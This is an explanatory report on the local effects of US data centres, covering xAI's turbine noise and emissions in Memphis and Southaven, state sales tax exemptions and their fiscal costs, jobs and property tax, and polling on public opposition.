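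The same resident said the noise at his house never fell below 40 decibels, according to Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Keeps Adding Deafening Turbines To Power His Data Centers*. That is about as loud as a quiet library, but he complained mainly about the constant high pitch. Linn Valley's draft rules would allow up to 45 dBA at night and 55 dBA by day at the nearest home. A plant could meet the night limit for much of the night and still keep people awake.

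Linn Valley also proposed to keep data centres at least 500 feet from homes, or 1,000 feet for large ones. In open air, doubling the distance from a single machine cuts its noise by about 6 decibels, so these setbacks should help with ordinary cooling equipment. They would not have been enough in Southaven, where the hum reached homes more than 2,600 feet away.

xAI built a sound wall there for $7 million, but neighbours told reporters that it made little difference, and one called it "the Temu sound wall", after the discount shopping site. Walls work poorly against low-pitched sound, which bends over them more easily. The company has since said it was spending millions on sound walls, silencers and quieter turbines. Readings at the same homes before and after each change would show whether they work.

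Residents filed a proposed class action in June 2026 over lost sleep and lost property value. xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to dismiss several of the claims, which the companies argue rest on "flawed legal theories", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

### Generators, turbines and the air in Memphis

Backup diesel generators emit soot and nitrogen oxides, but they normally run only for tests and emergencies. Virginia's legislative auditors concluded that the generators ran very little and that existing rules largely limited the harm.

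Gas turbines that supply a data centre's everyday power pollute far more. They burn gas at such high temperatures that nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides. These irritate the lungs, worsen asthma and help form smog, as Daniel Cohan, an engineering professor at Rice University, told Scientific American.

xAI announced its first Memphis data centre, later called Colossus 1, in June 2024, and soon began installing turbines without air permits. Aerial photographs in April 2025 showed 35. The city's mayor said only 15 were running, but thermal images taken later that month showed more than 30 in operation, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The centre represents the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, against xAI. After the NAACP threatened to sue that June, xAI removed the unpermitted turbines. The county then approved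 a permit for 15.

Early measurements in Memphis gave mixed results:

- Tests for the city found no dangerous levels of ten pollutants, but critics said they had left out ozone, according to De Chant (2025), in *Air quality tests around xAI’s Memphis data center raise questions*.
- Researchers at the University of Tennessee, working at the request of TIME, used satellite data and found that average nitrogen dioxide had risen by 3%, while peaks close to the site had risen by 79%.
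- Chunrong Jia of the University of Memphis modelled the emissions and found that they raised fine particles by only about 1% in two nearby neighbourhoods, according to The Mainstream (2025).

These findings are compatible because a site can have little effect on a city's average air quality and still cause high peaks in pollution nearby when the wind is weak. Jia's reassuring result also depended on what xAI said about its turbines (The Daily Memphian, *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality if company’s claims are*).

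### The Southaven power plant

The evidence is much stronger for xAI's second site. To power Colossus 2, in south Memphis, the company installed trailer-mounted turbines just across the state line in Southaven. Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines were "mobile" and needed no permit if they ran for less than 12 months. The company started with 18 turbines that August and had 69 a year later, according to *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026).

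Two groups of researchers used satellite measurements, and each found that nitrogen dioxide in the air above the site had risen by about half. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, compared the area with 655 other urban locations and found that its increase in spring and early summer 2026 was the most unusual at any of them since 2020. The increase grew as xAI added turbines, and it extended downwind. Neither the two nearby power plants nor construction could explain it.

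About 116,000 people live in the affected area, two-thirds of them in Tennessee, and 76% are Black. The satellites measure all the nitrogen dioxide between the ground and the upper air, so their readings don't show how much residents breathe. Official monitors on the ground could measure that, but the nearest is 25 kilometres away.

The two groups disagree about how much the turbines emit. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used the plume and the wind speed to estimate average emissions of 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per hour after February 2026. Qiang and colleagues added up the expected emissions of each turbine and got 216 kilograms per hour.

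The lower figure, 216 kilograms an hour, seems more likely. To reach 870 kilograms, the turbines without modern controls would have to emit about twice what Qiang and colleagues assumed, even if every one ran at full power all the time. Gas deliveries to the site also suggest a figure between 181 and 309 kilograms. But the lower figure is still more than four times the 47 kilograms an hour that Mississippi's permit allows for the 41 permanent turbines xAI is installing as replacements.

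Qiang and colleagues estimate that emissions at the lower figure cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, more than 80% of them outside Mississippi. Using the findings of a newer study of how particles affect health would raise the estimate to 8.5. If emissions matched the higher figure all year, the 4.4 estimate would rise to about 18, assuming that deaths increase in proportion to emissions. None of these totals includes asthma or deaths from ozone.

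Buying power from the grid would also have caused harm. The turbines emit more nitrogen oxides per unit of electricity than the regional grid, but the grid includes coal plants that emit more sulphur dioxide. Qiang and colleagues' main model estimates that the turbines and the grid do about equal damage to health when these pollutants and soot are counted together.

Selective catalytic reduction would remove most of the nitrogen oxides. It mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes the mixture over a catalyst, which turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Only 14 of the 69 turbines had this equipment. Those without it emitted about 0.46 kilograms of nitrogen oxides per megawatt-hour, compared with an estimated 0.04 for those with it. Tests on seven turbines fitted with the equipment in Abilene, Texas, found about 0.02. Fitting it to the rest of the Southaven turbines would prevent about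 88% of the estimated deaths.

On a new turbine, the health benefits of this equipment take nine or ten years to exceed its cost. A regulator who considers only the turbine's one-year stay in Southaven will therefore conclude that the equipment isn't worth the money, even though the same turbine may run elsewhere for decades.

The NAACP sued in April 2026, arguing that the turbines needed permits even if they were on trailers. The Justice Department backed xAI, citing the military's use of the company's chatbot, Grok. On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown let the case proceed and ruled that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air quality plan, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

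xAI says it is "rapidly removing" the trailers as it builds the permanent plant, and is investing in emission controls for the mobile turbines. Delays in getting the permanent turbines led the state to let 13 of the temporary ones stay beyond 12 months. The last temporary turbines must stop by July 2027. Under the current schedule, all the units with catalytic controls have to stop by the end of 2026, before most of the dirtier ones.

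## Do the tax breaks pay for themselves?

Officials who accept the noise, exhaust and demand for power from data centres usually expect tax revenue and jobs in return. State governments mostly lose money on their sales tax exemptions, but a county that hosts many data centres can gain a great deal. Whether the state and county together gain more than they lose depends mainly on how many of the centres would have come without the tax break.

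### Why states exempt servers

The industry argues that servers deserve the same treatment as factory machinery, which most states exempt from sales tax. A tax on a company's equipment raises the price of what it sells, and customers may then pay sales tax on that higher price too. On this view, the exemption isn't really a subsidy. But states apply the principle unevenly. In Virginia, a data centre generally has to invest at least $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs to qualify, according to Wingfield's *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026). A small company that buys the same server normally pays the tax.

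States also compete with each other for data centres. In 2009, when Apple seemed to favour Virginia over North Carolina for a data centre, North Carolina's legislature passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million to the company over three decades, and Apple went there. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a study of Georgia's exemption, describes Virginia's exemption as partly a response to that loss. By late 2024, 34 states had sales tax exemptions for data centres and another four had no sales tax, according to JLARC, the Virginia legislature's audit commission.

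The cost of such an exemption grows even when construction stays level, because operators keep replacing their servers. Suppose companies put $1 billion of servers into new data centres every year, replace them after five years, and would otherwise pay 6% sales tax. At first the exemption costs the public $60 million a year. The annual cost rises to $120 million in the sixth year, when the first servers need replacing, and to $180 million in the eleventh. If companies replace the servers every three years, as many AI centres do, the cost reaches $180 million in the seventh year.

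### Virginia's growing bill

Virginia's exemption covers replacements and upgrades as well as the first set of equipment. When the legislature passed the original version in 2008, officials expected it to cost $1.5 million a year, according to Clean Virginia (2026), a campaign group. The Commonwealth Institute, a think tank critical of the exemption, puts the forecast at about $2.1 million in *Virginia's Data Center Tax Debate* (2026).

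| Fiscal year | Cost to state and local government | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $1.5–2.1 million | Original forecast |
| 2021 | $56.6 million | Forecast made in 2016 |
| 2022 | $673.5 million | Reported by operators |
| 2023 | $928.6 million | Reported by operators |
| 2024 | $1,292.5 million | Reported by operators |
| 2025 | $1,941.4 million | Reported by operators |

Burns (2024), who was then the state's tax commissioner, gives the 2022 figure. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026) gives the last two.

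The Commonwealth Institute calculates that the cost has grown 900-fold since the first forecast. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 2008 exemption applied in very few places and the legislature did not adopt a statewide one until 2010. But the 2016 forecast was also much too low. Officials expected the exemption to cost $56.6 million in 2021, and it cost twelve times that the following year.

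Operators report these savings themselves and the state does not check them, but the 2025 figure fits the tax rates. Sales tax is 5.3% in much of Virginia and 6% in the north, where most of the data centres are, and the reported saving was 5.85% of the $33.2 billion in exempt purchases that operators reported. The 2022 saving was about 7.2% of that year's $9.4 billion in exempt purchases, which is higher than either tax rate, perhaps because some operators listed their cooling equipment under construction but still counted the tax they saved on it.

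Most of the benefit goes to a few large companies. JLARC found that five of them received 82% of it in 2023.

### How many data centres would have come anyway?

A tax break costs a state the full amount of the exempted tax if the data centre would have come anyway, but no revenue if it would have gone elsewhere, because the state would never have collected the tax. The share of projects that would not have come without the tax break is called the but-for share.

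Justice and Shepherd, of the University of Georgia, estimate that the state's tax exemption attracted 30% of its data centre projects and that the other 70% would have come anyway. For every dollar of tax that Georgia forgoes on projects the exemption attracted, it therefore forgoes another $2.33 on projects that would have come anyway, for a total of $3.33.

The university's previous evaluation, in 2022, assumed 90%, a figure taken from a 2019 JLARC study of Virginia because Georgia then had too little data of its own. For the new estimate, the researchers had records on 34 data centres that had used or applied for the exemption, along with a national database. They used a fixed-effects model, which follows the same places over time and so removes lasting differences between them, such as hurricane risk. They also adjusted for electricity prices, wages and the supply of workers.

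This is better evidence than a borrowed number, but it is still fairly weak. The researchers had to estimate employment at many data centres from their floor area. A legislature may also pass an exemption when the local industry is already about to grow quickly, which would make the exemption look more effective than it was.

The Virginia Economic Development Partnership, the state's development agency, still uses the 90% figure. Its head of research, Stephen Hartka, said incentives had brought the "overwhelming majority" of the state's data centres, according to Chow's *Why Tax Breaks for Data Centers Could Backfire on States*. JLARC provided some support for this. It pointed out that among the country's main data centre markets, only California and northern New Jersey charged the tax, and that both had surprisingly small industries for places beside Silicon Valley and New York City. But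 land and electricity are also expensive in both.

Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, found that at least ten states each give up more than $100 million a year. It counts all of this as lost revenue, which assumes, as Justice and Shepherd note, that every data centre would have been built in the same state without the tax break. But the economist Timothy Bartik, who reviewed research on business incentives of all kinds in 2018, concluded that they had decided the location of between 2% and 25% of the companies that received them.

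| But-for share | Who estimated it | Total tax breaks for each $1 that goes to an attracted project |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | JLARC, for Virginia in 2019 | $1.11 |
| 30% | Justice and Shepherd, for Georgia | $3.33 |
| 25% | Bartik's upper figure, for all industries | $4.00 |
| 2% | Bartik's lower figure, for all industries | $50.00 |

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the effect on one state with the effect on the whole country. If Virginia alone ended its exemption, some companies would build across the border, since every neighbouring state has an exemption too. If all the states ended theirs together, companies would still need the data centres and probably build most of them in the United States. A share of 90% could have been right for Virginia in 2019 but much too high for the country.

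It is probably too high for Virginia now as well. Companies struggle to find sites with enough power, so a state that can supply it has less need to offer a tax break. Chuck Hufstetler, a Republican who chaired the Georgia Senate's finance committee, told Chow that building quickly mattered more to the companies than cost.

The share also varies by type of data centre. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* estimates that state incentives equal about 2% of construction investment in counties where hyperscalers such as Amazon and Google build for themselves, and 62% in counties with colocation centres, whose owners rent space to other companies. A tax break is therefore more likely to sway the owner of a colocation centre than a hyperscaler.

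Even sceptical evaluations can overstate the loss. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) reports that the state gave up $474.2 million in tax revenue in fiscal 2025 and got back $41.5 million from the activity the exemption attracted, for a net cost of $432.7 million. But if 30% of the exempted activity would not have happened without the exemption, Georgia would never have collected about $142 million of the $474.2 million. Ending the exemption would still have raised about $290 million, after subtracting the $41.5 million the state would no longer have received.

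### Jobs and wages

A finished data centre employs few people for its size. Operators told JLARC that a typical building of 250,000 square feet has about 50 full-time workers, around half of them contractors. They earn about $100,000 a year on average. Construction employs as many as 1,500 people at its peak, but usually lasts only 12 to 18 months.

Data centre operators in Virginia invested $48.6 billion in fiscal 2025 and added 1,610 jobs. That year's tax break alone came to about $207,000 for each of the 9,395 jobs they reported in total. New York had offered Amazon about $112,000 per job over the whole deal for its Queens headquarters.

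Supporters reply that each of these jobs creates others. The Virginia Chamber of Commerce (2026) told legislators that every data centre job supports six more, while the Virginia Department of Taxation estimated a little over two. JLARC estimated that the industry supports 74,000 jobs a year in Virginia, but 80% of them are tied to construction, so most would disappear if companies stopped building.

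These totals come from models of how spending passes from one business to another. Such models usually assume that the workers would otherwise have been idle, which is doubtful when builders are competing for electricians. They also tend to make a tax break look good regardless of its effect on the budget. Georgia's auditors credit the exemption with adding about $1.26 billion to the state's economy in 2025, or nearly $3 for each dollar of net revenue lost. Nathan Jensen, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told Chow that throwing $100 into the air in a Walmart parking lot would also have a positive economic impact. He thought the important test was "does the state make its money back?"

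Bahar and Wright compared places with and without data centres, using local employment data from 2003 to 2024 for about 1,500 data centres and 52 projects that companies had announced and then cancelled. The cancelled projects are a useful comparison because developers had chosen those places for much the same reasons as the places where they built. In the ten years after a place's first large data centre opened, employment rose by 56% in data processing and 43% in telecommunications. That meant only 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county, and wages did not change.

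The comparison rests on only 52 cancellations, and some developers may have cancelled because the local economy or power supply had got worse. The results have also changed a lot since an earlier version, carried by Site Selection, in which employment rose by 4% to 5% and wages by 3% to 4%. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings, but the revised findings are not flattering to them.

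In *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities and rural economies barely feel*, Yue and Zeng (2026) found larger effects. They followed counties before and after their first data centre opened and compared them with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by 0.9% and wages by 1.1% in the first three years, and by about 3.5% and 5% in the longer run. Employment rose by 4.1% and wages by 5.5% in metropolitan counties, but the gains were negligible in less populous ones. Yue and Zeng think cities benefit more because they already have the contractors, suppliers and skilled workers that a data centre needs.

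Their urban estimate is probably too high. In a county with 200,000 jobs, a gain of 4.1% would be 8,200 jobs, which is a lot to attribute to a few buildings with 50 workers each. Some of the gain comes from counties that went on to attract several centres. But Bahar and Wright found that the places developers chose had already been growing faster than others, so comparing them with ordinary counties can make that existing difference in growth look like an effect of the data centre.

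Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, tried to deal with this problem by predicting where data centres would grow. They used each county's distance from older long-distance fibre cables and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980, combined with the industry's growth abroad. Predicted growth was associated with more jobs, more businesses and higher house prices between 1995 and 2020. The effect on construction jobs was strongest in the early years, and the effect on total payroll was less reliable. The very close fit between predicted and actual growth doesn't rule out other explanations for these results, because places with good cables and many college students would probably have benefited from the internet even without data centres.

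The data in the three studies mostly predate the newest campuses, so we can learn little from them about those sites. The studies do suggest that rural counties, where companies now plan to build most of their data centres, should expect few lasting jobs. The evidence that wages rise is even weaker.

### What a county can earn

The strongest argument for hosting data centres is the local property tax they pay. Loudoun County, Virginia, collected $733 million from them in fiscal 2023, or 31% of its revenue, according to JLARC. That is about $1,700 per resident. The county has used the money to build reserves and lower the tax rate on homes. Data centres also cost a county little in services, because their small workforce adds few children to the schools and few cars to the roads.

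Few places can expect as much tax revenue as Loudoun. Prince William County's industry was about a third the size of Loudoun's, but it brought in only $110 million, less than a sixth as much. Tax rates explain some of the difference. JLARC calculated that various Virginia counties would collect between $0.4 million and $10.8 million over five years from a data centre with $150 million of computers. The range was so wide because some counties had cut their rates drastically to attract the industry.

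Loudoun's income also depends on companies continuing to buy new servers. The county taxes computers on a smaller share of their value as they age, so if companies stopped replacing them, the taxable value would fall by four-fifths within four years. A county that has cut its tax on homes would then have to raise it again or reduce services.

In Georgia, the university's researchers averaged four campuses around Atlanta into one typical project worth more than $2 billion. It would owe $33.6 million in property tax, of which local governments would waive $5.9 million. They can collect the rest only if they value the property properly. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data centers promise tax gains for Georgia. But are they delivering?* reports that Fulton County valued a four-building campus at about $223 million, although its developer, QTS, had called it a multibillion-dollar investment.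 Critics say the county undervalues large commercial property, but its chief appraiser says the assessments meet state standards.

### How the state loses while the county gains

Virginia's figures for fiscal 2025 show how far the interests of state and local governments can diverge. Without the exemption, the state would collect 4.3 cents in sales tax on every dollar a company spends on equipment, and local and regional bodies would get the rest of the tax. The Virginia Department of Taxation also estimates what each side will collect in other taxes over five years from that year's investment and jobs. The first row below splits the sales tax by applying the state's 4.3% rate to the $33.2 billion of exempt purchases.

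| | State | Local and regional | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales tax forgone | $1,427 million | $515 million | $1,941 million |
| Other taxes collected over five years | $994 million | $2,077 million | $3,071 million |
| Difference | −$433 million | +$1,562 million | +$1,129 million |

The department estimates that Virginia gets back about 70 cents for each dollar of tax it gives up. JLARC's estimate is 48 cents, though it found that the state's other business incentives did slightly worse on average. The department's figure is higher partly because it counts tax from existing jobs, assuming that old data centres might close if their owners could not replace equipment tax-free.

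Christopher Kimm of Equinix, which runs data centres, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the exemption in effect moves tax revenue from the state to local government. That is fair, but the money does not reach every locality. Three northern counties have 80% of Virginia's data centre industry. A resident of the far southwest shares the state's loss but receives none of Loudoun County's property tax.

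The combined surplus of $1,129 million is also less certain than it looks, because it assumes the exemption caused all the investment. In a second calculation, the department assumes that 10% would have come anyway and paid sales tax, and finds that state and local government together were still $628 million better off with the exemption.

If the but-for share is 30% instead, the same method estimates that they end up about $2.4 billion worse off. They break even at roughly 77%. Supporters can fairly object that a building may generate property tax for much longer than five years, but the department also leaves out any tax breaks that the counties granted. Virginia's exemption may well have paid for itself at first, but it needs a very high but-for share to do so today.

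### The reversals of 2026

In February 2026 Virginia's Senate finance committee voted to let the exemption end in 2027. Its chair, the Democrat L. Louise Lucas, dismissed warnings that companies would leave. "I think they will continue to build in Virginia," she told reporters, according to WHRO (2026). The House of Delegates wanted to keep the exemption until 2035 and require cleaner energy in return. Governor Abigail Spanberger also opposed repeal without further study.

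Democrats controlled the governorship and both chambers, and the House speaker called the dispute "a civil war among Democrats". The dispute held up the budget for months and threatened to shut down the state government for the first time in Virginia's history. In mid-June the Senate offered to keep the exemption and instead charge a fee on data centres' diesel generators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026).

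On 22 June both chambers passed a compromise that keeps the sales tax exemption but taxes the electricity data centres use. *Virginia budget with data center tax moves to Spanberger’s desk* (Andrews, 2026) describes the tax as worth $1.2 billion over two years. Operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 to June 2028, including on power they generate themselves. The state keeps at most $600 million a year and returns anything above that to the operators.

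The new tax recovers less than half of the $1.3 billion that state finance staff expect the exemption to cost in fiscal 2027. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, it reaches its $600 million annual cap when data centres use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of around 6,200 megawatts. JLARC estimates that they were already using roughly 5,050 megawatts in 2024. Beyond the cap, further growth brings in no more revenue from this tax, while new servers keep adding to the cost of the exemption.

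The Data Center Coalition, the industry group, said the tax would drive investment away, and a climate group complained that the state was still subsidising some of the world's richest companies. Lucas promised to keep working on the issue. A legislative committee must recommend by 15 December 2026 whether to change the exemption or raise money from data centres in some other way.

Other states have gone further or tried different limits. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, signed a law that bars state tax incentives for data centres, according to Yue and Zeng. Washington limited its exemption to first-time investments, Clean Virginia reports, which should stop the cost from growing each time companies replace their servers. Texas's governor, Greg Abbott, has proposed ending his state's exemption, according to The Commonwealth Institute. The exemption's forecast cost had risen from $157 million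 in 2023 to $1 billion in 2025.

Florida had already narrowed its exemption in 2025, limiting it to data centres with at least 100 megawatts of computing load. That change is harder to defend because it keeps the tax break for the largest companies, which seem the least likely to need it, and takes it from smaller operators, whose decisions it is more likely to affect.

The companies have begun to make concessions too. In January 2026 Microsoft announced that it would stop seeking local tax breaks, and its president, Brad Smith, wrote, "We'll pay our full and fair share of local property taxes." The company had previously received tens of millions of dollars in such breaks in Georgia, and a data centre being built for it in Union City has one worth $75 million. If Microsoft keeps building at the same pace without tax breaks from local governments, that will suggest those governments gave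 up the money for nothing. The promise covers only local taxes, so Microsoft can still claim the state sales tax exemptions.

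## What do opponents say they object to?

Microsoft's promise to pay its full property taxes will win people over only if their objections are financial. Pollsters have asked Americans about data centres many times since 2025, but the results differ so much that even the level of opposition is hard to determine. In the same week of August 2026, Heatmap Pro found 75% of voters against a data centre near where they live, and Public First found 46% of adults against one in their community.

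### Why the polls disagree

Some of the organisations behind the polls have an interest in the results. Heatmap Pro, whose August poll is described in NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026), belongs to the energy news site Heatmap. It sells information about local opposition, so it gains when companies worry about that opposition. Public First worked with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants more data centres. ITIF published the results in *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026). Milltown Partners, a communications firm, advises leading AI laboratories, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*. Its report, *Behind the Backlash* (2026), came with suggested messages for improving public opinion.

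Gallup, Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center have no obvious stake in what opponents say. Their results appear in Jones (2026), *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) and the Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026).

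| Pollster | Dates | Who answered | Where the data centre would be | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | November 2025 | 1,000 Americans | In your area | 40% | 32% |
| Gallup | 2–18 March 2026 | US adults | In your area, to support AI | 27% | 71% |
| Milltown Partners | 10–20 May 2026 | 6,872 registered voters | Near your home | 38% | 34% |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July 2026 | 1,320 adult citizens | In your area | 14% | 61% |
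| Public First | 8–12 August 2026 | 2,007 adults | In your community | 26% | 46% |
| Heatmap Pro | 8–13 August 2026 | 2,045 registered voters | Near where you live | about 15% | 75% |

Part of the gap comes from people with no firm view. Gallup offered four answers, from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose", and about 2% of respondents chose none. In the Harvard, Milltown, Annenberg and Public First polls, 25% to 28% took neither side.

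The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the National Security Institute at the University of Virginia, came close to testing this. Its June 2026 survey used almost the same wording as Gallup's but added "No opinion" as an answer. It found 65% opposed and about 17% in favour, compared with Gallup's 71% and 27%. Opposition was growing between the two surveys, so the extra answer probably lowered measured opposition by more than six points.

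Even among people who took a side in August, 83% opposed a data centre in Heatmap Pro's poll and 64% did in Public First's. Public First also asked about nine other kinds of development, including housing and warehouses, and Harvard asked about other facilities too. People may react more mildly to a data centre when comparing it with other buildings.

They seem to react more strongly after reading about its use of resources. YouGov, which carried out Harvard's survey, ran another for the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) a month later and found more than 60% opposed, even though respondents could answer "not sure". But Caltech's respondents had first read that a Microsoft data centre in Iowa used 11.5 million gallons of water in one month while training an AI model, as Clark and Halsey (2026) explained in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*

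Voters also object more when a data centre would be closer to home. In April 2026 Change Research, a polling firm that works mainly for progressive clients, found that 53% of voters opposed building data centres across the country, 65% opposed building them locally and about 74% opposed building them on property near their own homes. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) puts support for a data centre near home at 17% to 18%.

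That makes it hard to explain why, a month later, 38% of Milltown's respondents supported a data centre near home. Offering a neutral answer can't account for this, because it draws people away from support as well as opposition. Milltown's clients would presumably like that figure, but not the firm's finding that 49% wanted a moratorium and only 16% opposed one. Milltown's estimate of opposition still looks too low.

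Mentioning AI made little difference to opposition in a Change Research poll. The poll used two versions of its question, one describing data centres as powering technologies such as AI and the other only as storing and processing data. Opposition to building them nationally was 55% with AI and 51% without, and the local results were almost the same. Many voters probably assumed the data centres were for AI even when the question didn't mention it.

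Comparing answers within one poll avoids most of these problems. Gallup asked about a local nuclear power plant in the same way, and only 53% were opposed. Opposition to nuclear plants has not passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001. In Public First's list of ten developments, data centres had the least support by a wide margin, behind power plants. Americans clearly dislike the idea of a local data centre, though the exact share opposed is uncertain.

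Many of these opinions are not very firm. In another Caltech survey in March 2026, 45% of people were unsure about a national ban, 35% supported one and 20% opposed it. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) reports that about 10% backed a ban at some level of government but supported a data centre in their own county that the ban would have stopped.

### How quickly opinion changed

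Since wording matters so much, the best evidence of change comes from pollsters who repeated their own questions:

| Pollster | What people said | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | Oppose building in local area | 26% (March 2025) | 65% (April 2026) |
| Heatmap Pro | Oppose one near where they live | 42% (August 2025) | 75% (August 2026) |
| Politico | Oppose one within three miles of home | 28% (January 2026) | 50% (October 2026) |
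| Pew Research Center | Mostly bad for quality of life nearby | 30% (January 2026) | 49% (July–August 2026) |
| Annenberg | Oppose building in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |

The Politico figures come from Politico's *Poll* (2026), and the Pew figures from Kennedy's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026). These series aren't entirely independent, because Embold Research, which carries out Heatmap Pro's polls, is part of Change Research. But pollsters with different methods and interests all found a large increase in opposition. In Heatmap Pro's polls, opposition rose fastest between February and May 2026, from 51% to about 70%.

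Many former supporters must have changed their minds. Support in Heatmap Pro's polls fell from about 43% to 15% in a year, while the undecided share fell only from about 15% to 10%. In Annenberg's polls, support fell by seven points and the share taking neither side fell by about five.

News coverage may have helped turn people against data centres. In January, a quarter of Americans told Pew they had heard nothing about them. Among those who had heard a lot, 67% thought data centres were mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026, *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas, from the environment*). But people who already disliked data centres may also have paid more attention to news about them.

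After the midterms, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* gave a lower figure than Gallup's or Heatmap Pro's. Rasmussen asked a different question, so the lower figure doesn't show that opposition had eased by late November.

### The reasons people give

In April 2026 Gallup asked members of its online panel to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned data centres' heavy use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, such as more traffic or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher bills. Pollution, including noise, was mentioned by 16%.

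Fewer opponents brought up AI. Gallup put 14% of them in a category for negative views of AI and 13% in one for specific worries about it. Andy Masley, who blogs about AI and the environment, points out that the same people may be in both categories, so the share who brought up AI could be from 14% to 27%.

AI looks much more important when people choose from a list. In May, Verasight, a survey company that sponsored its own poll, asked 1,000 adults what they would think about if a company proposed a data centre in their community:

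| Consideration | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Higher energy or water prices | 59% |
| Harm to the environment | 50% |
| Job losses from AI or automation | 44% |
| AI changing society for the worse | 37% |
| More local jobs | 27% |
| More local tax revenue | 27% |
| AI changing society for the better | 14% |

The figures in Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) cover supporters as well as opponents, so they aren't directly comparable with Gallup's. People also pick worries from a list that they might not have thought of themselves, whereas they tend to answer an open question with only the first few things that come to mind. The true share of opponents who are concerned about AI is probably between the two figures, but AI doesn't seem to be most opponents' first concern.

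Verasight also found that 40% of respondents would consider signing a petition against the proposal and 28% would consider contacting an official to oppose it, compared with 10% who would contact one in support. People often do less than they tell pollsters, but this imbalance may help explain why public comments at council meetings are so negative.

Electricity use is the most common environmental worry. When Caltech asked people in March for their biggest environmental concern about data centres, 45% chose it, compared with 27% for water use and 12% for groundwater contamination. Only 5% chose noise, although it's one of the main complaints of people who live beside a loud site. Most Americans have never lived near such a site, so they may not expect noise to be a problem.

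People increasingly connect data centres with their own electricity bills. The share who said data centres had helped drive up power prices rose from 28% in August 2025 to 53% in May 2026 (Meyer, 2026, *The Backlash to the Boom*). The evidence for this belief is stronger in the PJM grid region than in the country as a whole.

In a poll described in E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*, support for a local data centre halved if it would add $10 to monthly energy bills. Data centres already add about that much to a typical PJM household's bill through capacity prices.

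Stephen Ansolabehere, the Harvard political scientist who designed the November 2025 survey, tried to find out which concerns matter most without asking people directly. Respondents predicted how a data centre would affect electricity prices, pollution, jobs, economic growth and quality of life in their area. He then compared each respondent's predictions with whether that person supported one.

People who expected lower electricity prices were 36 percentage points more likely to support a data centre than people who expected higher ones. This link shrank by about half when Ansolabehere took all five predictions into account at once, because people who worried about prices often worried about other things too. Quality of life had the strongest link with support. Axios described it as twice as important as electricity prices, while Harvard's Salata Institute, in *On data centers, local vibes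 matter more than electricity prices* (2026), described it as nearly three times as important as any other factor.

This result is less informative than it sounds. "Quality of life" can cover noise, traffic, pollution, jobs and the look of a place. Some people may also dislike data centres for another reason and then tell a pollster that one would make life worse. The link between the two views would be just as strong, even though concern about quality of life didn't cause the opposition.

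### Do local harms explain it?

Masley argues that most people oppose data centres for the reasons they give, mainly the local effects on water, electricity and the environment. He cites Gallup's open-ended responses and a Fox News poll from July 2026, in which few opponents gave AI as their primary reason. He also notes that the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed about the same since around the release of ChatGPT, while opposition to data centres has risen sharply.

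Masley has long argued that critics exaggerate data centres' use of water, and he admits that this conclusion is convenient for him. But he also believes advanced AI is dangerous, and says he would have found it more satisfying if the public were reacting to that danger. He thinks years of alarming and sometimes false news stories have led people to expect serious harm from data centres.

Annenberg's polls support part of his argument. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in about four months, but the share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade was 42% in the spring and 39% in the summer, a difference within the margin of error. Growing dislike of AI therefore can't explain the rise in opposition.

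Existing dislike of AI could still explain some of the rise in opposition. Someone who has distrusted AI since 2023 may only recently have learned that the large building proposed nearby is for AI, or that the council can refuse it. They would then turn against data centres without changing their view of AI. Annenberg could test this by checking whether opposition rose most among people who already disliked AI.

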